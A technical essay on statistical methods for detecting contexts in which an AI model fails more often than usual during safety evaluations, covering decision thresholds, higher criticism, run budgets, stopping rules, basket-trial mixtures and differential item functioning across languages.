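A target of 10% is a convention, and it doesn't account for the consequences of missing a deviator. In a safety evaluation, a false flag may lead to an afternoon of extra testing, while a miss may mean releasing a model that writes insecure code for one group of users.

Let a miss cost M and a false flag cost F, and let d be a context's deviation probability. If the evaluator flags the context, the expected cost is (1 − d) × F. If not, it is d × M. Flagging is cheaper when

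d > F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a context is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 0.1. A threshold of 0.9, which is the local rule with a 10% target, makes sense only if a false flag is nine times as bad as a miss, and few safety evaluators would agree that it is.

In the running example, a context with five failures has a deviation probability of 0.29 and one with four has 0.08. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore reduces the number of failures needed for a flag from seven to five. In the last column of the table, a false flag counts as 1 and a miss as 9.

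| Failures needed for a flag | Deviators caught | Expected false flags | Expected misses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56% | 0.02 | 3.5 | 31.4 |
| 6 | 62% | 0.19 | 3.1 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.26 | 2.6 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 73% | 6.96 | 2.2 | 26.5 |

The lower threshold catches 67% of deviators instead of 56%, but adds about 1.2 false flags. Lowering it to four failures would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 12 times as bad as a false flag. An evaluator who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false flag would also flag the Tibet configuration in CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, which had a deviation probability of 0.24.

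Statisticians call the rule with the lowest expected cost the Bayes oracle. According to *Asymptotic Bayes-optimality under sparsity of some multiple testing procedures* (2010), rules that control the false discovery rate can come close to it, but only under certain conditions. The two approaches give different results in the running example, where about 19% of the flags at a bar of five failures would be false, nearly twice the 10% target. Minimizing expected cost seems better when someone will retest every flagged context anyway. A target for the false discovery rate makes more sense if the list goes straight into a public report.

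With a low threshold, the list also depends more on the statistical model. If the core failure rate were 3% instead of 2%, the deviation probability at five failures would fall to 0.08, and a context would need six failures to be flagged. Correlated runs would be worse, because they could put ten or more core contexts on the list instead of 1.26.

The calculation so far treats every miss as equally bad, although missing a context that fails 60% of the time is much worse than missing one that fails 4% of the time. *Capturing the Severity of Type II Errors in High-Dimensional Multiple Testing* develops a procedure that weights misses by their severity. A simple version for failure rates makes the penalty for a miss proportional to the deviator's excess over the core rate. A deviator with five failures has an estimated rate of 10.9%, about nine percentage points above the core, which is half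 the average excess in the slab. Flagging it is then worthwhile only if missing an average deviator is at least five times as bad as a false flag, compared with about two and a half times when all misses count equally. At a ratio of nine to one, the threshold for flagging stays at five failures under either calculation.

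## How many runs it takes to find a deviator

With 50 runs per context, the evaluator in the running example will find most of the severe deviators and few of the mild ones. Suppose the evaluator flags a context when its deviation probability is at least 0.9, which requires at least seven failures. A context that fails 20% of the time has a 0.90 probability of being flagged. That probability falls to 0.23 for a context that fails 10% of the time, and to 0.01 for one that fails 5% of the time, which is still two and a half times the core's failure rate.

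The next table changes only the number of runs, keeping the same prior and threshold of 0.9. The last column averages over the whole Beta(1,4) slab.

| Runs per context | Failures needed for a flag | Chance of a flag at 5% | At 10% | At 20% | Share of all deviators flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 1% | 23% | 90% | 56% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 55% | 99.8% | 66% |
| 200 | 15 | 8% | 91% | over 99.9% | 74% |
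| 400 | 22 | 35% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 84% |

To have about a 90% chance of flagging a context, the evaluator needs 50 runs if the model fails there 20% of the time, 200 if it fails 10% of the time and 1,000 if it fails 5% of the time. For 400 contexts, the total is 20,000 runs at the 20% failure rate and 400,000 at the 5% rate. The last column rises slowly because the model fails less than 10% of the time in about a third of this slab's deviators. The column cannot reach 100% with any realistic number of runs, because some deviators have failure rates very close to the core's and others are safer than the core.

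If missing a deviator is much worse than raising a false flag, it makes sense to lower the threshold to five failures in 50 runs. This raises the chance of a flag from 23% to 57% for a context that fails 10% of the time, and from 1% to 10% for one that fails 5% of the time. All of these figures assume independent runs, so repeats of the same prompt provide less evidence.

### Unusually safe contexts stay hidden

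After 50 runs, a deviator that never fails can't be distinguished from the 36% of core contexts that also have no failures. The evaluator would need about 410 runs per context to reduce the expected number of core contexts with no failures to 0.1. But a context that always fails stands out after three runs, because the probability that a core context fails three times in a row is only eight in a million.

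Counting the contexts without a failure doesn't help much either. If none of the eight deviators ever failed, the expected count would rise from about 146 to 151, and chance alone changes that count by nearly ten. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2015) proves a general version of this. In its model, half of the deviators have more events than the core and half have none, and a test based on the number of zeros becomes useless as the number of units grows.

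A low core rate makes exceptionally safe contexts hard to detect. They would be easy to detect in CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, where the ordinary rate of vulnerable code was 19%. At that rate, a core context would produce no vulnerable code in 50 independent runs only about once in 38,000 such sets of runs.

### Knowing that deviators exist

An evaluator may be able to tell that some contexts deviate without being able to tell which. The standard tool for this is higher criticism, a test that the statistician John Tukey introduced with a story, which Donoho and Jin (2015) retell in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. A young scientist runs 250 tests, finds 11 results significant at the 5% level, and is excited until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed to score the whole body of tests:

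HC = √N × (share significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

The young scientist's score is −0.43, and Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would be meaningful. Donoho and Jin compute the score at every level α up to one half and keep the largest value, because nobody knows in advance which level will best reveal the deviators. Taking the maximum raises the score that chance can produce. They simulated 1,000 tests with a version of the score that ignores p-values below 1/N, and found that the threshold for significance at the 5% level was 3.17. This threshold hardly changed with the number of tests.

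In the running example, if all 400 contexts were core, about 1.3 would have five or more failures on average. With the eight deviators, about 6.7 would. That gives a higher criticism score of 4.7, so the evaluator would usually learn that some contexts deviate. But they would rarely need higher criticism to learn this, since a single context with ten failures is already convincing.

The method becomes more useful when all the deviators are mild. Suppose all eight fail 5% of the time. With 50 runs per context, the expected score stays below 1 at every cutoff, so the evaluator would probably notice nothing. With 200 runs, about one context would have 11 or more failures if all were core, and the eight deviators raise that count by about 3.3. The score is then also about 3.3, enough to raise an alarm in roughly half of such evaluations. But each deviator has only an 8% chance of being flagged,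 so on average 0.6 of the eight would be flagged.

The test depends on knowing how core contexts behave. Donoho and Jin applied it to gene measurements from leukaemia patients and got a score of 6.1. The p-value was about 0.00005 when they assumed normal noise, but about 0.01 when they estimated it by randomly shuffling the data. An evaluator can similarly shuffle the results among the contexts many times and compute the score after each shuffle, which also avoids having to know the core failure rate. If several runs use the same prompt, their results should stay together in each shuffle.

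### How strong a deviation has to be

Statisticians have worked out exactly where detection becomes possible when the number of contexts is very large. The basic model has N measurements with noise of variance 1. A share q of them come from deviators, which all lie μ standard errors above the core. To study what happens as N grows, theorists write

q = N^(−β) and μ = √(2 r log N),

so that β measures how rare the deviators are and r how strong. For β between 1/2 and 1, meaning fewer than about √N deviators, detection requires r to exceed

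- β − 1/2, if β is at most 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is larger.

Below this boundary, no test does better than guessing in the limit. Yuri Ingster found the boundary in the 1990s, and Donoho and Jin (2004) proved in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above it. Unlike the ideal test, a likelihood ratio, higher criticism doesn't require knowing how many deviators there are or how strong they are.

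Identifying the deviators takes stronger deviations than detecting that some exist. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives two further boundaries. If r is below β, the deviators are practically inseparable from the noise. If r is above β, most of them can be identified, and if it is above (1 + √(1 − β))², all of them can be, without a mistake. The table converts the three boundaries into standard errors for two cases, one with about six deviators in 1,000 contexts (β = 0.75) and the other the running example (β = 0.65).

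| Goal | 1,000 contexts, about six deviators | 400 contexts, eight deviators |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that some exist | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Begin to name them | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Name them all | 5.6 | 5.5 |

*Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) points out that the middle boundary equals √(2 log(1/q)), so it depends on q, the share of contexts that deviate, and not on the number of contexts. If one context in 50 deviates, the evaluator can begin to name deviators when their deviations reach 2.8 standard errors, whether the test covers 400 contexts or 40,000.

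These limits hold for very large N and are too optimistic for 1,000 contexts. At 1.9 standard errors, the six deviators would add about 0.7 to the 1.3 core contexts expected above three standard errors, which is too small an increase to notice. An alarm that goes off when any context exceeds 3.9 standard errors has a 5% chance of a false alarm and would detect these deviators only about 15% of the time. Deviations of 3.2 standard errors would raise that to 77%. So at this scale, the evaluator can reliably detect that deviators exist only when their deviations are nearly large enough to identify them individually.

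Reaching the boundary for naming deviators also doesn't ensure that the evaluator will name them all correctly. At 3.2 standard errors, the best cutoff equals the deviators' true value, so noise pushes half of them below it. The evaluator would flag about three of the six, along with 0.6 core contexts on average. At 5.6 standard errors, the list would be exactly right about three times in four. Donoho and Jin say in their review that the transition is not sharp at finite N, but that the zone between easy and nearly impossible is fairly narrow when N is reasonably large.

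The gap between detecting that deviators exist and identifying them is much wider in huge data sets. Donoho and Jin simulated data sets of a million measurements in which one in a thousand came from a deviator two standard errors from the core. Higher criticism clearly separated these data sets from noise. But an evaluator who flagged every measurement with a deviation probability above one half would catch only about seven of the 1,000 deviators, along with about four false flags. A company that monitors millions of conversations could face this problem, but an evaluator with a few hundred contexts will not.

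For the same reason, such an evaluator gains little from using higher criticism instead of checking the largest measurement. In theory, the two methods are equally good when fewer than N^(1/4) of the N contexts are deviators, which is about 4.5 for 400 contexts. With eight deviators in 400 contexts, the detection boundary is 1.35 standard errors for higher criticism and 1.42 for the largest measurement.

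Real deviators also differ in strength, which makes it easier to detect that they exist. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) shows that when strengths vary up to some maximum, the maximum determines whether detection is possible in the limit. In the running example, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the eight deviators fails more than 30% of the time. That context would show that deviators exist, but it would not help the evaluator identify the mild ones. Nearly all of this theory also assumes a single measurement per context. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) extends it to several measurements per context and warns that compressing them into one number can lose information. This extension would suit an evaluator who scores every run for several kinds of failure.

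### When each run can only pass or fail

The basic model assumes that everything is normally distributed, so even a single measurement of a context can be arbitrarily far from the core. A single pass/fail run carries much less information. Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2015) study pass/fail data in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Sparse Binary Regression* to help find rare genetic variants that affect disease. Their results apply to N contexts with n runs each, where the core failure rate is one half.

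With one run per context, no test can detect deviators that may lie on either side of the core, however many or strong they are. If the core fails half the time, and half of the deviators always fail while the other half always pass, a randomly chosen context still fails with probability one half, so the data look exactly like fair coin flips. If all deviators lie on the same side, the total number of failures can reveal them, but only if there are more than about √N of them.

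With more runs, the outcome depends on how n compares with log N. When deviators are sparse and n is far smaller than log N, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that no test works in the limit, even if the deviators fail every time. For example, with 1,000 contexts and five runs each, about 31 core contexts will fail all five by chance, give or take 5.5. Six contexts that always fail would be hard to distinguish from that chance variation. When n is far larger than log N, the normal theory applies again, and higher criticism again reaches the boundary.

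An evaluator looking for rare failures is in a better position, because a core context almost never fails repeatedly. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but a rough argument gives a comparable limit. A core context fails all n of its runs with probability p0^n, so the expected number of such contexts is below one when

n > log N / log(1/p0).

Finding a deviator among 400 contexts requires nine runs at a core rate of one half and only two at a core rate of 2%. These figures come from a heuristic, not a proved result, and apply only to deviators that always fail.

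The same reasoning extends to a deviator with failure rate p1. The chance that a core context has at least as many failures as this deviator has on average is at most exp(−nD), where

D = p1 log(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The evaluator therefore needs roughly n > log N / D. In the running example, this gives 20 runs for a context that fails 20% of the time, 71 for 10% and 368 for 5%. At these counts, a typical deviator only begins to stand out from the unluckiest core contexts, so a dependable search needs two or three times as many runs, as the first table shows. By this rule, CrowdStrike's 250 runs per configuration were barely enough, because detecting an increase from 19% to 27.2% among 121 configurations takes about 241 independent runs.

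The number of runs needed per context grows only with the logarithm of N, so searching more contexts adds few runs to each one. A context that fails 20% of the time needs 20 runs when there are 400 contexts and 36 when there are 40,000.

Arias-Castro and Wang's results on counts of rare events support using a simple method here. When each core context has far more than log N expected failures, the normal boundary applies. When each has far fewer, a different boundary applies, and a Bonferroni correction on the largest counts is as good as any test. The running example is closer to the second case, because each core context has one expected failure and log N is 6.

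Taken literally, the formula puts the detection boundary at about 3.2 expected failures per deviator, or a rate of 6.4%. But if all eight deviators failed at that rate, the Bonferroni threshold of seven failures would detect at least one of them less than a third of the time. *Locally sharp goodness-of-fit testing in sup norm for high-dimensional counts* (2024) also cautions that this result is too coarse to give a precise constant. The result is useful in practice because it shows evaluators that a more elaborate test would not make up for too few runs.

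### Spending more runs on suspicious contexts

Giving every context the same number of runs is wasteful, because most of them soon look ordinary. Suppose the evaluator has 20,000 runs and starts with 20 per context. About 137 contexts will fail at least once, and the evaluator can use the remaining 12,000 runs to give each of these another 87. Compared with splitting the 20,000 runs equally, this raises the chance of flagging a context that fails 10% of the time from 23% to 59%, and the share of all deviators flagged from 56% to 67%.

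The drawback is that the evaluator gives up on some deviators after the first stage. A context that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of showing no failures in 20 runs. That chance is 12% for a context that fails 10% of the time and 1% for one that fails 20% of the time. On average, the evaluator will abandon 1.3 of the eight deviators. These are mostly mild, so few of them would have been flagged if the runs had been split equally. But it would be a mistake to report the abandoned contexts as safe, because 20 clean runs lower the deviation probability only from 2% to 0.5%.

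Another option is to keep the 50 runs per context and retest every context with four or more failures. About 13 contexts will meet that threshold, seven of them core contexts. Running each another 200 times takes about 2,600 runs, or 13% of the original budget, and raises the share of deviators flagged to about 70%. Doubling the runs in every context would take 20,000 more runs and raise the share to only 66%.

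The evaluator should combine the runs from both stages when computing the final deviation probability, including the first-stage results that prompted the retest. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so unlike an ordinary p-value, it needs no correction for reusing those results. *Knowing When to Stop* uses the same principle to justify looking at the results while an evaluation is still running.

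Finding one deviator takes far fewer runs than finding all of them. Computer scientists study this as the most biased coin problem, in which someone flips many coins to find one that lands heads unusually often. Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, give a strategy that, under a particular Bayesian model, minimizes the expected number of further flips whatever the results so far. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (2016) cites a lower bound for any strategy, even an adaptive one, under which the number of flips must grow at least in proportion to 1/(q × D), where D is again a divergence between the two kinds of coin.

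For a deviation share of 2% and failure rates of 2% and 20%, the bound is a few hundred runs multiplied by an unknown constant smaller than one. An evaluator who only needs one example of bad behaviour, perhaps to show that a model isn't ready for release, might therefore manage with a small fraction of the 20,000 runs. Even an ideal strategy needs many runs when deviators are rare, because it has to check about 50 contexts on average to find one.

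### Stopping rules can miss rare failures

*Knowing When to Stop* describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing during an evaluation once the 97% credible interval for a score is narrower than a limit the user sets, such as five percentage points. It applies this rule both to single test items and to groups of items. In nine trial settings, it would have cut the planned runs by between 57% and 97% while changing the average scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

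Those results concern averages, which eight deviators among 400 contexts barely affect. If an evaluator treated all the contexts as items in one group, optstop could end the group once its average was precise. In one of the nine settings, it would have stopped after 54 of 2,000 planned runs on 200 items, leaving at least 146 items with no runs. Each context should therefore be its own group, which is consistent with the paper's warning that coarse groups can hide differences.

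The program does have a safeguard for rare events. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so it tests for longer. In one simulation, the success rate was set to about 1% and was 0.65% in the full data of 2,000 runs. Without the safeguard, testing stopped after 120 runs and gave an estimate of 2.7%. With it, testing stopped after 910 runs and gave 0.8%. The early estimate was too high, probably because the program's default prior is centred on a success rate of 50%. In a search for deviators, such an error could make an ordinary context look suspicious.

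The safeguard is meant to find rare successes, such as a model that occasionally solves a very hard problem. It has no effect when the success rate is near 100%, because, according to the paper, a model with a 99% success rate needs fewer observations. If an evaluator scores good behaviour as a success, a context that fails 5% of the time has a success rate of 95%, so the safeguard doesn't apply. For it to apply, the evaluator would have to score the unwanted behaviour as the success and also raise the 1% threshold, since both the core rate of 2% and a deviator's 5% lie above it.

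The number of rare failures the program would miss depends on the width limit. With a limit of five percentage points, its rule for single items would have it stop testing a context after about 58 runs if none failed. A context with a true failure rate of 5% has a 5% chance of producing that many clean runs. With a limit of ten points, the program would stop after about 28 clean runs, and the chance rises to 24%.

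Interval width is a poor guide for this search. A context that fails 20% of the time would need about 1,200 runs to bring its interval below five percentage points, although 50 runs are usually enough to flag it. *Knowing When to Stop* distinguishes rules based on precision from rules that stop once the evidence clearly favours one hypothesis, and it uses the first kind because most evaluators want to describe performance. Searching for deviators is closer to choosing between hypotheses. The evaluator could give every context a minimum number of runs, stop testing those whose deviation probability is very high or very low, and spend the remaining runs on those in between. With a minimum of 50 runs, a context that fails 5% of the time has an 8% chance of showing no failures before the evaluator can drop it, compared with 36% for a minimum of 20.

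## When contexts are not exchangeable

The calculations so far used one core failure rate, one deviation share and one slab for all 400 contexts. Exchangeability justifies this. Contexts with different failure rates can still be exchangeable, as long as the evaluator knows nothing before the test that makes one context more likely than another to deviate or fail.

Evaluators usually know something about how contexts differ, such as which prompts are in Swahili, which users are teenagers and which tasks let the model run code. Developers have less training text in some languages, and a tool adds steps that can go wrong, so the model probably behaves differently in these contexts. Contexts that share one of these features also tend to shift together, and the prior described so far can't represent that.

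### Fifty languages with the same problem

Suppose the model fails 2% of the time in each of 350 contexts. The other 50 contexts are different low-resource languages (languages with little training text), and the model fails 8% of the time in each. The evaluator keeps the core rate at 2% and q at 0.02, and flags contexts with a deviation probability of at least 0.9. To be flagged, a context needs at least seven failures in 50 runs.

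A language with a failure rate of 8% has a 10% chance of seven or more failures, so the evaluator will flag about five of the 50 languages and report them as odd, although only luck separates them from the rest. A second test would again flag about five, probably none of them from the first list. Most of the other languages will look safe. One with four failures, the expected number, gets an estimated failure rate of 2.5% rather than the true 8%.

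The model really does fail more than 2% of the time in the five flagged languages, so the flags are not false discoveries. But the list is misleading, because a developer who reads it might collect more data for only those five languages when all 50 need it.

Estimating q from the data barely helps. With the core rate still at 2%, the best-fitting q would be about 6%, roughly half the share of contexts that actually differ. A language with six failures would then have a deviation probability of 0.89, just below the threshold for flagging it.

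### A deviation share for each group

One repair lets q depend on what the evaluator knows about a context:

log(q_i / (1 − q_i)) = a + b x_i,

where x_i is 1 for a low-resource language and 0 otherwise. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* uses a different formula for the same purpose. A language model gives each unit a weight w_i from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to matter, and the prior sets

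q_i = s × w_i^η / (average of w^η over all units).

Here s is the overall deviation share and η controls how strongly the weights affect q. If s is 2%, η is 1, and the 50 low-resource languages have a weight of 5 and the other contexts a weight of 1, then q is 6.7% for the languages and 1.3% for the rest. Six failures would then give a deviation probability of 0.90 in a low-resource language and 0.62 elsewhere. When η is 0, every context has the same q. The suggested prior puts half its probability on that value, so bad weights can drop out of the model. In one set of simulated regressions, good weights cut the estimation error by about three quarters, while random weights left it almost unchanged.

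This repair suits a group in which deviators are more common but still exceptional, such as a set of agent tasks where a few involve a broken tool. It works badly for the 50 languages. The best-fitting q for that group would be about 96%, which is a sign that something is wrong with the group as a whole. But the prior still assumes that each deviator's failure rate is drawn separately from the slab. The method would flag about 39 of the languages, and even a language with no failures would have a deviation probability of about 0.8.

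### A core rate for each group

The evaluator can instead give each group its own core rate:

log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = μ_g + δ_i,

where μ_g is the core value of group g, in log odds, and δ_i is zero for most contexts. This extends the earlier version with covariates. The 50 languages have 2,500 runs between them, enough to estimate their core rate of 8% with a standard error of about half a percentage point. The evaluator can then report the shift in the group as a single finding, and none of the 50 languages is likely to get a flag of its own.

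The drawback is that real deviators within the group become harder to find. With a core rate of 8%, a language needs 14 failures to be flagged. If the model fails 20% of the time in a language, that language has an 11% chance of reaching 14 failures, compared with a 90% chance of reaching seven. A report that lists only deviators would therefore leave out some of the worst contexts. The evaluator should also report each context's estimated failure rate, or the probability that it exceeds some acceptable limit.

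The method also assumes that the evaluator has drawn the groups correctly and that most contexts in each group share a rate. In a group of three contexts, the evaluator can hardly tell from the data which one is the exception. Partially pooling the group values helps when groups are small.

Many contexts belong to several groups at once. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of methods for finding test questions that work differently for different groups, describes a model for this case. The model adds the separate effects of, say, gender and language, and treats only the remainder as specific to the combination. Suppose low-resource languages raise the failure rate from 2% to 8%, and agent tasks raise it from 2% to 4%. Added in log odds, the two effects predict a failure rate of about 15% for agent tasks in low-resource languages. An agent task in Swahili with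 that failure rate isn't a deviator, though the rate is still bad for its users.

### Several core groups

If the evaluator doesn't know which contexts belong together, the prior can have more than one spike:

p_i = c₁ with probability w₁

p_i = c₂ with probability w₂

p_i ~ Beta(1,4) with probability q.

Let c₁ be 2% and c₂ be 8%, with weights of about 86% and 12%, leaving 2% for deviators. A context with six failures then has a 90% probability of belonging to the second core, 7% of being a deviator and 3% of belonging to the main core.

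The table shows what each approach does with the low-resource languages. The last column is for a single language in which the model fails 20% of the time.

| Statistical model | Deviation probability at six failures | Failures needed for a flag | Languages flagged, out of 50 | Chance of a flag at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One q, one core rate | 0.71 | 7 | 5 | 90% |
| Separate q for the group | over 0.99 | 3 | 39 | over 99% |
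| Separate core rate for the group | 0.01 | 14 | under 0.01 | 11% |
| Two core rates, membership unknown | 0.07 | 12 | 0.02 | 29% |

The evaluator must either choose the number of cores or let the data determine it, as with the flexible slab of Cai and colleagues. That slab pulls small deviations toward zero and larger ones toward the nearest cluster, so fifty languages near 8% would be drawn toward 8% instead of 2%. With 50 runs per context, though, the clusters overlap heavily. A low-resource language with no failures would almost certainly end up in the main core, because this model doesn't take into account that the language is low-resource.

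### Mixtures from clinical trials

Medical statisticians face the same problem in basket trials, which test one treatment on several diseases or subtypes of a disease at once. A subtype may have only a handful of patients, so borrowing information from the others is tempting, but one subtype may respond quite differently. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, proposed a mixture for this. As *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) writes it, the log odds of a response in subtype k are

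θ_k ~ Normal(μ, σ²) with probability w_k

θ_k ~ Normal(m_k, v_k) with probability 1 − w_k.

The first line is ordinary partial pooling. Like a narrow spike, its distribution has some width, so it assumes that the subtypes drawn from it are similar but not necessarily identical. The second line gives the subtype its own prior, which the analyst fixes in advance and which data from the other subtypes do not change.

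Wojciekowski (2022), in *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, reruns two of the original examples. One is a trial on ten subtypes of sarcoma, a kind of cancer, with between two and 29 patients per subtype. The model gives each part of the mixture a weight of one half. Two subtypes had no responders. The estimated response rate was 5% for the one with 13 patients but 13% for the one with two, because two patients provide very little information, so the estimate depends more on the prior and the other subtypes.

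The other example simulates 10,000 trials for each of several scenarios, with four groups of 10 or 20 patients. The prior has two exchangeable parts, centred on response rates of 10% and 30% and weighted one quarter each, and a separate part weighted one half. In one scenario, three groups had a true response rate of 10% and the fourth had 50%. The fourth group's average estimate was 47%, and it was correctly declared promising in 95% of trials, so the mixture mostly kept the other groups from pulling its estimate down. But the fourth group also made an ordinary group look better. The other group of ten patients was wrongly declared promising in 15% of trials, compared with 8% when all four groups had a response rate of 10%.

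The analyst also has to choose the weights. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) points out that there is often little or no information about them before a trial. The data update each subtype's probability of belonging to the exchangeable part, and *An adaptive phase II basket trial design* (2017) notes that subtypes expected to be similar may turn out to differ. But a handful of subtypes provide little information about the weights themselves, so fixing them at one half is a reasonable compromise. With 400 contexts, one half would be a poor choice because the data can supply a better value.

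The mixture wouldn't treat the 50 languages as a group either, unless the prior included a second exchangeable part for them. It would model each language that looked unusual without using data from the other 49.

*A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) adds a middle option, in which a subtype shares the shape of its dose–response curve with the others but keeps its own baseline. An AI evaluator could do the same when testing a model in each language with and without a tool. The languages would share an estimate of how much the tool raises the failure rate, and each would keep its own baseline rate.

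### Test questions that favour one group

The closest precedent for the whole problem is in educational testing. A question shows differential item functioning if people of the same ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a mathematics question with difficult wording might be harder for students still learning the language of the test. Psychologists have used spike-and-slab priors to find such questions. Most questions form the core, and the few that behave differently for one group are the deviators.

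The difficulty is telling a few odd questions apart from a real difference in ability. In a standard model,

log odds of a correct answer = a × ability + d + δ,

where d is how easy the question is, a is how strongly the answer depends on ability, and δ is the extra advantage or disadvantage for one group. Now add a constant c to the ability of everyone in that group and subtract a × c from δ for every question. All the probabilities stay the same, so no amount of data can distinguish the two descriptions. Testers normally solve this by choosing anchors, which are questions they assume to be fair to both groups.

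A bad anchor distorts all the estimates. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions whose true values of δ are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the tester uses the fifth question as the anchor, the values become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The three fair questions now look unfair, the most unfair one looks fair, and the group's average ability appears 0.8 too high.

If nobody knows which questions are fair, the tester can assume that most of them are. Choosing the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of δ sets the median δ to zero, which is correct here because three of the five questions are fair. If three of the five were unfair in the same direction, the true median would not be zero and the method would give the wrong answer. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* defends the assumption for uses such as detecting cheating, where few questions are affected.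 However, *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* cites research that found unfair questions across many educational and psychological tests, with language and culture among the possible causes.

#### What the simulations found

The published evidence for spike-and-slab priors is encouraging, but it comes from a setting with many more parameters per unit than an AI evaluation. Brandt, Chen and Bauer compared priors for tests in which many personal characteristics could affect each question. According to the University of Tübingen's *New Publication* (2022), they found that normal priors and priors with a small variance can miss affected questions, and that a spike-and-slab prior or something similar is necessary to find the relevant effects among so many. The finding about normal priors matches how a single normal prior behaves in the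 running example.

*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) evaluated a related method that needs no known anchors and assumes that few questions are unfair. In simulated tests with 25 questions and 500 or 1,000 people, it detected unfair questions better than a conventional method given one or five true anchors. In some settings with large effects or more people, it did about as well as the conventional method given ten.

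The assumption matters more when many questions are affected. In *Statistical inference for the penalized EM algorithm to test differential item functioning* (2023), a lasso-based method was overcautious when few questions were affected, wrongly flagging fewer fair questions than expected by chance, but it wrongly flagged too many when many were affected.

Han, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Group Differences and Measurement Fairness in Process Data*, used a horseshoe prior to study the steps people take while solving a problem on a computer. They simulated 36 conditions, 100 times each, and report that the method recovered the parameters well and effectively detected the steps affected by unfairness. They rely on the assumption that most steps are unaffected, yet the main setting of their prior implies that 76% to 82% of steps are affected. They chose this setting because they consider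 missed unfairness worse than false alarms, and they got similar results with settings that imply fewer affected steps. At most five of the 18 steps in their simulated data were affected, so the results don't show how the method would perform if as many steps were affected as the main setting implies.

An evaluator who wants to copy a spike-and-slab prior from this literature should check whether it can set effects exactly to zero. *Multidimensional constructs and moderated linear and nonlinear factor analysis* (Padgett, 2026) gives a version designed for the Stan software that multiplies each effect by a number between zero and one. This shrinks effects smoothly but never sets one exactly to zero, so the number is not the probability that a context deviates.

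#### What carries over to AI evaluation

Suppose an evaluator runs the same 50 tasks in English and in Swahili. In 30 of them the failure rate is 8% in Swahili and 2% in English, and in the other 20 it is 2% in both. Using the median rule, the evaluator would treat the increase as the normal effect of Swahili and report the 20 unaffected tasks as unusually safe. A spike-and-slab prior with an unknown core value would probably give the same result, because the core tends to settle on the value shared by the most contexts.

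This ambiguity is less serious than it would be in a school test, because an evaluator can observe failure rates directly, while nobody can observe ability directly. The model fails more often in 30 tasks whichever group counts as the core. The ambiguity affects only whether we describe the result as a problem with Swahili or with those 30 tasks.

If the automated grader might be harsher in Swahili, the full problem returns, because the scores alone can't separate the grader's errors from the model's. Responses scored by people then serve as the anchors.

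*Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning* describes the same ambiguity over time. If every question may become easier or harder between two years, we cannot use the data to separate those changes from a change in the students. An evaluator who updates the grader while comparing two versions of a model has the same problem.

### Whether languages differ sparsely or densely

All of these methods work best when most contexts have something in common. For languages, the most useful evidence comes from *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Its statistical model splits each score into effects of the benchmark, the language and the AI model, then estimates how much of the language effect is predictable from features such as script, language family and the amount of text available.

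After adjusting for model and benchmark, scores varied across languages with a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points on tests of knowledge and understanding and 8.8 points on tests of reasoning. When Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the languages into five tiers by available resources, average accuracy on reasoning rose from 38% in the lowest tier to 71% in the highest. All ten pairs of tiers differed significantly on both kinds of test. This looks like dense heterogeneity, with scores spread along a gradient instead of most languages sharing similar scores and a few standing apart. How dense it looks depends on which languages are tested, since a test of ten European languages would probably find much less variation.

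Most of the variation was also predictable from language features, which explained 79% of the variance between languages on understanding and 92% on reasoning. Accounting for them reduced the standard deviations to 3.5 and 2.1 points. An evaluator can therefore remove most of the problem by including such features in the core rate.

The number of runs partly determines whether there still appears to be a core after that. At an accuracy of about 50%, a score from 50 runs has a standard error of seven points, so a remaining spread of 3.5 points would be hard to detect and most languages would appear to belong to the core. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the same spread would be obvious. A narrow spike would then fit the data better than a spike at a single value.

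The seven models largely agreed on which languages were hard, so much of the gap is common to all of them. The smaller part that is specific to each model matters most to someone looking for one model's peculiarities. After controlling for everything they had measured, Uppadhyay and colleagues found that particular pairings of model and language still explained 7% of the variance on understanding and 9% on reasoning, with typical deviations of about five points. They attribute these deviations to undisclosed choices of training data. An evaluator could isolate such deviations by testing several models on the same contexts and including the other models' average failure rate as a covariate.

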